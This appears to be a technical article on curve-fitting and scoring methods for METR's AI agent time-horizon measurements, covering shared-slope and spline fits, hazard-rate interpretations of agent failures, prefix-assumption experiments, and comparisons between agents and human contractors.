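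Two common scores measure how good such predictions are, and lower is better for both. Log loss is minus the natural log of the curve's predicted probability for the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Predicted success | Log loss after a success | Log loss after a failure | Brier score after a success | Brier score after a failure |
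|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning their average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If an agent passes 70 percent of its runs, predicting 70 percent gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while predicting 50 or 90 percent gives 0.25. Log loss is the log-likelihood from METR's fit with its sign reversed. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it, whereas the Brier score of a single prediction never exceeds 1.

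### Hiding whole families

In METR's March note, Barry hid one agent's results on one task family, fitted a curve to the remaining data, and scored the curve's predictions for the hidden tasks. Repeating this for every pairing of the 20 agents and 79 families takes about 1,600 rounds for each kind of curve.

Hiding single tasks instead of whole families would make flexible curves seem to predict better than they do. Suppose 18 tasks each take people about an hour. Nine are crossword tasks from one family, and the agent fails them all. The other nine are unrelated tasks, and it passes six. A very flexible curve predicts roughly the average result of the visible tasks near one hour. If only one crossword task is hidden, the prediction is 6/17, or 35 percent, and the log loss on the hidden failure is 0.44. If all nine are hidden, the prediction is 6/9, or 67 percent, and the log loss on each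 failure is 1.10.

The first score is better only because the curve was fitted to data that included crosswords, so it doesn't measure how well the curve would predict a new kind of one-hour task. A less flexible curve such as the logistic gains less from this leakage because it can't bend to follow one task family.

### Barry's alternatives

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's fit. Most are ways of stopping an agent's occasional failures on easy tasks from flattening its whole curve.

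| Curve | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Gives all agents the same β |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 |
| Ceiling with correlated runs | Also allows for an agent's runs at the same task tending to agree |
| Cauchy | Replaces the logistic curve with one that levels off much more slowly |
| Weibull | Replaces the logistic curve with one from survival analysis |
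| Squared-error logistic, squared-error Cauchy | Keep the curve but minimise the squared gaps between predicted and observed success |
| Monotone spline | Joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises |
| Isotonic | Takes the best-fitting curve of any shape that never rises |
| Local linear | Fits a line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data |
| Rolling average | Averages the results of tasks within a factor of two in length |

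The reliability ceiling is based on human reliability research, which suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The ceiling changes the logistic curve only mildly. If an agent fails one in ten easy runs where the logistic curve predicts 99.9 percent success, the ceiling lowers the average log loss on those runs from 0.69 to 0.52. A correct prediction of 90 percent would score 0.33.

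Barry's version with correlated runs is also mild, because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between an agent's runs on the same task, compared with about two-thirds in METR's GPT-5 example.

The Cauchy curve predicts many more failures on short tasks than the logistic curve does. If the two are equally steep at the 50 percent point, the Cauchy curve predicts 91 percent success where the logistic predicts 99 percent. But it is symmetrical, so it also predicts 9 percent success on very long tasks where the logistic predicts 1 percent.

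The Weibull curve is lopsided. Its formula is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k, where k plays a similar role to β. With k = 0.6, it predicts 82 percent success at one eighth of the horizon and 9 percent at eight times the horizon. A logistic curve with β = 0.6 predicts 78 and 22 percent at the same two task lengths.

Squared-error fitting keeps the same curve shape but penalizes confident mistakes less than log loss does. For tasks that an agent passes 90 percent of the time, log loss penalizes a prediction of 99.9 percent about as much as one of 50 percent. The squared differences from the true rate are about 0.01 and 0.16, so squared error penalizes the 99.9 percent prediction far less.

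#### How far the horizons move

Claude Opus 4.6 is the agent most sensitive to the choice of curve. Across reasonable curves, its 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The March note lists several of these results only after correcting for errors in the human times, but it also gives the size of each correction, so readers can work out the original horizons to within a percent or two.

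| Curve | Opus 4.6, 50% horizon | Opus 4.6, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The alternative curves mostly shorten recent agents' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and often lengthen their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. These changes are small compared with the bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But the 50% horizons mostly shift downward, which suggests that METR's published values for the strongest agents are somewhat too long.

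### The shared slope

The shared slope had the best log loss and Brier score on the hidden families. Barry arrived at it by changing METR's regularisation penalty to pull each agent's slope towards the average instead of zero. Predictions kept improving as the penalty grew, and an infinitely strong penalty gives every agent the same slope.

The published horizons imply what that slope is. After the correction for human-time errors, Opus 4.6's shared-slope horizons are 7 hours 51 minutes (471 minutes) and 90 minutes. The correction lowered both by 6 percent, so it cancels out of their ratio:

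$$\frac{471}{90} = 5.23 \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5.23} = 0.84$$

The same calculation on METR's private tasks alone gives 0.83. Opus 4.6's own slope is 0.60, so sharing makes its curve considerably steeper.

| Human time | Opus 4.6 with its own slope | Opus 4.6 with the shared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% |
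| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

#### Why fewer parameters predicted better

An agent's fitted slope, β, reflects both its real slope and luck in which tasks the suite contains. For the idealised suite used earlier, with 162 unrelated tasks spread evenly from one minute to 30 hours, standard formulas for logistic regression give the estimated β a standard error of about 0.12.

The slopes implied by METR's published horizons for six recent agents range from 0.60 to 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so chance alone could produce most of the differences between them. Opus 4.6's slope is two standard errors below 0.84, but one such result among 20 agents would not be unusual.

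If the agents' real slopes are similar, fitting a separate slope for each agent mostly adds noise to the predictions. A shared slope pools the evidence from all the agents. It introduces error if some agents really have steeper curves than others, but Barry's result suggests that this error is smaller than the noise it removes.

A shared slope also prevents the odd effects of METR's two-parameter fit, such as crossing curves and 80% horizons that shrink after a success on a long task. With the slope fixed, an extra success at any task length increases both the 50% and 80% horizons. But every agent's 80% horizon is then its 50% horizon divided by 5.2, so reporting it adds no information about how agents differ in reliability.

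METR did not adopt the shared slope for its headline figures. Its results page describes a logistic fit for each agent, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon ranges from 4.3 to 6.3 among the agents added in April and May 2026.

#### What held-out scores can't settle

Most of the other logistic fits, the Weibull curve and the local linear fit predicted about equally well in Barry's test. These fits included METR's logistic both with and without the regularisation mistake, which had changed recent horizons by up to 20 percent, so a curve can evidently predict well and still give a noticeably wrong horizon.

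In the table for Opus 4.6, the two curves differ by only five percentage points at eight hours, even though their horizons differ by three and a half hours. If one prediction is exactly right, the other's average Brier score is worse by 0.05², or 0.0025. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the agent's success rate on them has a standard error of about nine points, and the results can hardly distinguish the two curves.

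In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) found instead that isotonic curves predicted best. Across 18 agents, they had a Brier score of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for METR's logistic, and a log loss of 0.368, compared with 0.376. Gulyas describes the test only as five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is hidden in turn. If Gulyas split the data by task rather than by family, the isotonic curves could have benefited from the leak in the crossword example. Barry did not single them out as predicting whole families well.

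Isotonic curves also make awkward time horizons because they fall in steps, and the horizon depends on where one step crosses 50 percent. Gulyas's horizons for o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are all between 1.6 and 2.0 hours, probably because all six curves drop at the same few tasks. METR's figures are 2.0 hours for o3 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5.

The flexibility also reduces precision. An isotonic curve's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many for a logistic curve. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work properly for isotonic curves, so Gulyas uses smaller samples, whose size is the number of tasks raised to the power 2/3. For 228 tasks, each sample has about 37.

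### One bend shared by all agents

Barry's splines gave each agent its own flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks at most. Nguyen and Fithian also let the curve bend, but required it to bend in the same places for every agent. Their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 agents, published in October 2026, is the most thorough test so far of METR's choice of curve.

Nguyen and Fithian start from the shared-slope fit, after confirming Barry's finding with a stricter test. Barry hid a task family from one agent at a time, so the other agents' results on that family could still influence the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian hid each family from all the agents at once, and the shared slope still beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores.

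Their Model 1 replaces the log of human time with a function f:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{agent}} - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the agent's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's fit assumes that f is a straight line. Model 1 makes f a spline that never decreases, with pieces joined at four interior points. Kwa recommended this kind of constrained spline in METR's January note. Because the agents share one spline, Model 1 needs only a few more parameters than the shared-slope fit.

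Model 2 uses the same kind of f within a fuller account of how the results arise:

1. A task's human time determines its expected difficulty, through f.
2. The task's family shifts that difficulty by a random amount, and the task itself shifts it by another. The typical size of both shifts can vary with human time.
3. The agent's ability and the task's difficulty determine its expected chance of success.
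4. The agent's actual chance at that task varies randomly around the expected one, since an agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.
5. Each run succeeds or fails independently with that actual chance.

Step 2 accounts for related tasks directly, so Model 2 doesn't need METR's square-root weights. Step 4 makes an agent's runs at the same task tend to agree, so six identical results don't count as six separate pieces of evidence. Nguyen and Fithian produce a success curve by averaging the predictions over the range of difficulties at each human time, which gives the marginal reading that Moss and Barry favour.

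#### The twelve scores

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with log loss, the Brier score and two measures that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly.

The score for the 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 for every failed run on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for every successful run on a longer task. If the agent passes a task 80 percent of the time, the expected penalty per run is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 when the horizon is above that task's length and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when it is below. The two are equal only when the success rate is 80 percent, so the true horizon gets the best expected score. The score for the 50% horizon works the same way, with a penalty of 0.5 in both cases. Because a score at a single success rate is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian average it over success rates up to five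 percentage points on either side.

Each of the four scores was calculated with three weightings, which give every task equal weight, give every task family equal weight, or use METR's compromise between the two. Models 1 and 2 both beat the shared-slope fit on all 12 resulting scores.

Those 12 wins are not independent evidence, because they all use the same runs and predictions, and an unweighted Brier score is exactly twice the average of the horizon scores over all success rates. Most of the improvement comes from agents in the middle of the capability range, and for most individual agents the interval around the difference includes zero. The advantage is clearest at success rates above 40%, so the analysis offers less support for changing 20% horizons.

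A simpler method did nearly as well as both models. It estimates difficulties and abilities from the results alone, then fits a spline to the relation between difficulty and human time. This suggests that the improvement comes mainly from allowing f to curve, and that Model 2's added complexity matters less for predicting average success.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

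A hypothetical slope shows how much this matters. If β were 0.84 throughout, an agent whose horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes would go from 24 to 75 percent success on eight-minute tasks. If the slope within the stretch were only 0.1, the same rise in horizon would require success on those tasks to increase only from 47 to 53 percent. A small gain in ability, or a little luck, could then move the horizon across the whole stretch.

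Earlier work treated the relation between task difficulty and log human time as linear. Moss judged a log-linear form decent in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the original 170 tasks from agents' results and found that a linear relation with log human time explained 81 percent of the variation in difficulty. The relation could still be flat between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range covers less than a quarter of the suite's logarithmic scale and a line can fit well overall while being wrong there.

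Nguyen and Fithian leave two explanations open when difficulty varies widely without rising with task length. Either difficulty is hard to predict at those lengths, or human time is the wrong predictor. Orientation time may be part of the cause. It varied so much in METR's recordings that a ten-minute task could contain anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work, which would make the listed time a poor guide to the task's difficulty.

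#### Whose horizons change

The estimates change most for six agents, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their success rates pass through 50 percent within the flat stretch, where METR's straight line predicts a steady decline but the observed rates are nearly level. For GPT-4o, the bent curve fits the observed rates visibly better.

The strongest agents pass most tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and their success rates fall to 50 percent at task lengths of several hours, where f is nearly straight. The shared-slope fit, Model 1 and Model 2 therefore give these agents almost the same curves. For the weakest agents, the curves differ mainly on tasks so long that the agents rarely succeed.

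This agreement strengthens the case for the shared slope at the top of the suite. Bending the curve makes little further difference there, but giving Opus 4.6 its own slope raises its horizon from about 8 hours to 12. The held-out evidence favors 8 hours, though both figures are very uncertain because the suite has few long tasks.

### An ability score in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted Model 2's ability estimates, the α values, without converting them into human times. Ability has no natural unit, so they chose the zero point and scale that brought the estimates as close as possible to METR's published horizons on a log axis. The estimates then matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, visibly more closely than Model 2's own horizons did.

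Rescaling the ability scores improves the fit somewhat, but two constants can't make badly ordered or unevenly spaced scores fit this well. METR's method evidently measures general ability on the suite very consistently, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

When all agents share a fixed slope, the fit sets each agent's horizon so that the agent's predicted and observed success rates have the same weighted average over the whole suite. Two agents that attempt the same tasks and have the same weighted average success rate therefore get the same horizon, whichever tasks they passed. The horizon is in effect a total score expressed in minutes. METR instead fits a separate slope for each agent, which weakens the link between score and horizon, but evidently not by much.

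A local bend in f has little effect on a total score based on tasks from one second to 30 hours, but it greatly changes the human time that score converts to if that time falls within the bend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the match would have failed if f had been much further from a straight line.

Equal distances on METR's chart are therefore better interpreted as equal increases in ability than as equal ratios of task length. With a shared slope of 0.84, a tenfold increase in the fitted horizon anywhere on the chart multiplies an agent's odds of success on any given task by about seven. But an agent that METR places at 4 minutes may not have a 50 percent success rate on 4-minute tasks, and an agent placed at 15 minutes may be only slightly better than it.

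Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting agents' predicted success on tasks that take humans fixed amounts of time, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the agents' release dates. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, so the difference between those lengths means little for what an agent can do. For readers who mainly want to track progress, they suggest plotting the ability scores themselves, although these are not in minutes and hours.

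The same problem could recur with longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. A straight-line fit would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch. If difficulty levels off among tasks that take several days, going from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon could require as little new ability as going from 4 minutes to 15. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026 and included an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

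## What the slope says about how agents fail

Several researchers have used METR's success curves to infer how agents fail during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest account, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, perhaps because a long task consists of many small steps that must all go right.

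With a constant failure rate, success falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Setting S to 0.8 gives the ratio of the two horizons METR reports:

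$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322$$

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, give a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. He also drew half-life curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that they fit about as well overall as the logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two.

More recent agents are further from the prediction. For the six agents whose horizons Metavert quotes, the ratio is between 0.10 and 0.23. Their slopes β, between 0.60 and 0.96, are also too shallow, since a half-life curve's slope in log-odds is close to 1 on very short tasks, 1.39 at the horizon, and steeper on longer tasks. Part of the gap could come from failures on easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes.

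### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) replaced the half-life curve with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. Setting κ = 1 gives the half-life curve. The failure rate falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every agent, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. The table compares three of these shapes at the same 50% horizon.

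| Human time | κ = 1 (half-life) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton interpreted this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors throughout. More capable agents had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned against relying on this too much, because the two parameters are correlated and the data are limited. The Weibull curve also fitted no better than METR's logistic.

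The results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every agent. Ord was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A more human-like κ would explain this, but the fitted κ for Opus 4.5 was much like other agents'. The gap is now somewhat less puzzling, because the 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon in the first published figures but is 6 times in METR's corrected figures on the larger suite.

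### Why the curve alone can't show it

A success curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from beginning to end, so an apparent fall in the failure rate may only mean that some tasks are harder than others. For example, the rate could appear to fall even if an agent had a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and three hours on the rest.

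| Human time | Success, harder half | Success, easier half | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13% | 79% | 46% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 63% | 32% | 30% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 50% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 hours | <0.1% | 40% | 20% | 21% |

The failure rate seems to fall by more than half, although it is constant within each task. Nearly all the successes at three or four hours come from the easier half of the tasks, so the average there reflects their lower failure rate.

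Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao turned it into a precise result in November 2026, using classical mathematics: any logistic success curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The case β = 1 takes one line. Let the failure rate λ vary between tasks, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at human time t is then

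$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

which is METR's formula with β = 1. A shallower curve needs a wider spread of rates.

Anyone can check whether this applies to an agent by comparing its two published horizons. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so β is at most 1 exactly when that ratio is at most a quarter. All six recent agents pass this check, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet is so close to the boundary that its result depends on how its 15-minute 80% horizon was rounded.

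Zhao's more general model gives each task a difficulty Z and lets the failure rate change during the task:

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^{k}}$$

The exponent k means the same as Hamilton's κ, but for a single task instead of the average over tasks. Any k of at least β can produce exactly the same logistic curve, given a suitable spread of task difficulties. The curve for Opus 4.6, where β = 0.6, is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls (for example, k = 0.8), stays constant or rises. Only a slope above 1 would show that the rate rises, because k would then have to be above 1 too.

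The same goes for Weibull fits, where a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and varying difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53. So Hamilton's κ values for agents are not evidence that failure rates fall.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs contain information that the curve leaves out, namely how often two runs at the same task both succeed. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, that probability is p², and squaring Zhao's formula gives

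$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^{k}}$$

Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant failure rate, the longer task is twice as long. The next table shows how k affects an agent with β = 0.8.

| Failure rate during a task | k | Chance that two runs both succeed, at the 50% horizon | Length at which both succeed half the time |
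|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 0.42 h |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 0.50 h |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 0.71 h |

Frequent agreement between runs is evidence of a rising rate because it means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. These differences flatten the average curve, so if its slope is still 0.8, the curve for tasks of equal difficulty must be quite steep.

METR's example of a GPT-5 agent, whose slope is about 0.8, gives a rough illustration. If the agent always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon and passes half its runs on another third, two runs both succeed at least 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 42 percent of the time, more often than they would at a constant failure rate. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found that four runs all succeed half the time at a task length 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With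 a constant failure rate, that length would be four times shorter.

Reading k as a fact about what happens during a task takes four assumptions:

- Runs at the same task are independent. If a server fault spoils several runs together, they agree more often and k comes out too high.
- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.
- The average success curve really is logistic.
- The first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

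METR's data can't settle the last one, because no task in the suite comes in two lengths. Zhao proves that if the results of finished tasks are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of those results can show that it is false. The results show only whether the agent got the whole task right, and as long as success falls with length, one can draw a single declining curve through the success rates, whatever happened in the early steps.

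### What METR's runs show

Zhao applied the method to 33 agents from the original suite and 20 from Time Horizon 1.1. The table lists five of the strongest agents on the larger suite, with Zhao's estimates converted to k. The last column uses only pairs of runs from different batches, which reduces the risk from shared faults.

| Agent | β | k | 95% interval, all pairs of runs | 95% interval, different batches |
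|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 | too few tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.4 | 0.95 to 3.6 |

In the main analysis, no agent's interval was entirely below 1 for any choice of data, so the runs show no sign of a falling failure rate. Among agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely above 1 for all five on the original suite and for nine of the ten on the larger one.

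This evidence for a rising rate is fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, the count on the larger suite dropped from nine of ten to none. The median k across all eligible agents was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with timed tasks and 1.0 with estimated ones. The combined figure is suspicious because it is higher than either part, although the medians cover slightly different sets of agents. Estimated times are most common among long tasks, so the mix of timed and estimated tasks changes with length, and Zhao shows that such a change can bias k in either direction.

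Dependence between runs could also affect the estimates on the original suite. A leftover correlation of 0.57 or more would bring one of the five leading agents' estimates down to a constant rate, and Zhao's test for shared faults within batches can't rule out a correlation that large. The different-batch results avoid this problem, and all five agents' intervals remain above 1 there, but these results still depend on the prefix assumption.

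### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption directly in four experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each before seeing its results. (Zhao kept dated records and file hashes but did not use an external registry.) The task was a chain of simple sums. The AI model received a starting number and two lists, and had to calculate

$$x_k = a_k\, x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for each step k (here just a step number). A 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task, with the same numbers, so Zhao could compare performance on identical steps. Each experiment used 100 new chains and eight runs per chain at each length. Three experiments tested Qwen3-8B, a small open AI model, and the fourth tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on chains of 48 and 96 steps, because it found 24 steps too easy.

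| Experiment | Steps compared | Drop in correct runs when the task is twice as long | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same sampling settings | First 24 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | First 24 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
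| gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48, so the prefix assumption is false for this task. Some gpt-oss-20b runs gave no readable answer, but even if every such run on the long task is counted as correct, that model's success rate on the first 24 steps still drops by at least 22.8 points.

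Most of the drop on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the AI model lists of 48 numbers but asked for only 24 steps. Lengthening the lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens (the word fragments an AI model reads). Asking for more steps with the lists held fixed lowered it by 1.3 points, which could be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the two drops were 16.9 and 11.4 points, and both were clear.

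This biases k upwards. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, success falls faster with length across tasks than it does within any one task. In the pilot, Zhao got k = 7.4 by applying the repeated-run method to finished tasks of different lengths, but 3.8 by applying it to checkpoints within the long task. Nobody knows whether METR's tasks have a bias of this size. If they do, correcting for it would roughly halve the estimates for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which would put all three close to a constant rate.

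The failure rate rose within the long chains. If it had stayed constant or fallen, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was 49.5 points below that square. This comparison assumes only that runs are independent and doesn't require the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked it to do the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up long work could therefore help, provided someone can check the intermediate result.

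Sums are very different from software engineering, and these AI models had no tools. Step-by-step records of agents at work provide somewhat more realistic evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a September study of agents in production decision-making, measured reliability per step and found a failure rate that accelerates with length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which one mistake makes another more likely. GPT-4's file edits in one coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap must come from difficult files, which cause both the first failure and the next. But in repeated runs of another benchmark, departing from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance of departing again at the next call, even with the task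 and AI model held fixed. Independent steps, the simplest mechanism behind a constant failure rate, wouldn't produce that increase.

Benchmark designers could test this on realistic tasks with modest effort. Zhao recommends recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still on track, and writing short and long versions of some tasks with the same opening.

### Comparing agents with people

The human contractors' success curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope β of about 0.55, which is shallower than the slope for any of the six recent agents. Ord calculated that if people failed at a constant rate, their success rate would fall from 50% at an hour and a half to about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

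The human curve may be flatter because people are better than agents at catching their own mistakes, or because it averages over people as well as tasks. Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate. Repeated runs can't separate these explanations, because people remember tasks they have already attempted. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 is therefore even weaker evidence about how people fail than the agents' κ values are about how agents fail.

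METR considers the contractors' 98-minute time horizon artificially low because of how it paid them. Their slope may be misleading too, because contractors who lack the right expertise can fail a 20-minute task as easily as a five-hour one, and failures that don't depend on task length make the curve shallower.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human curve anyway. Its argument is that a fixed 50 percent standard has no connection to human performance, since METR's own contractors fall below it on two-hour tasks. The proposed human-relative horizon is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one:

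$$\ln t^* = \frac{\beta_a \ln h_a - \beta_p \ln h_p}{\beta_a - \beta_p}$$

The subscripts a and p stand for the agent and people. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite, was more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. That limit was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

The last figure arises because the formula divides by the difference between the slopes. In base-2 units, the slope was 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people, so a small error in either changes the result greatly. The post warns against taking the figure literally and recalculates the horizon using a hypothetical stronger group of people, who complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent. Against this group, Opus 4.5's horizon is 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

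A more basic objection is that an agent can do well on this measure by failing easy tasks, because those failures flatten its curve towards the human slope. One commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's results were partly due to surprisingly poor performance on tasks well below its horizon. METR's corrected figures for the same agent show how much this matters. They give it a slightly longer 50% horizon and a much longer 80% horizon, yet with the human curve unchanged, its human-relative horizon falls from 800,000 years to about 70 hours.
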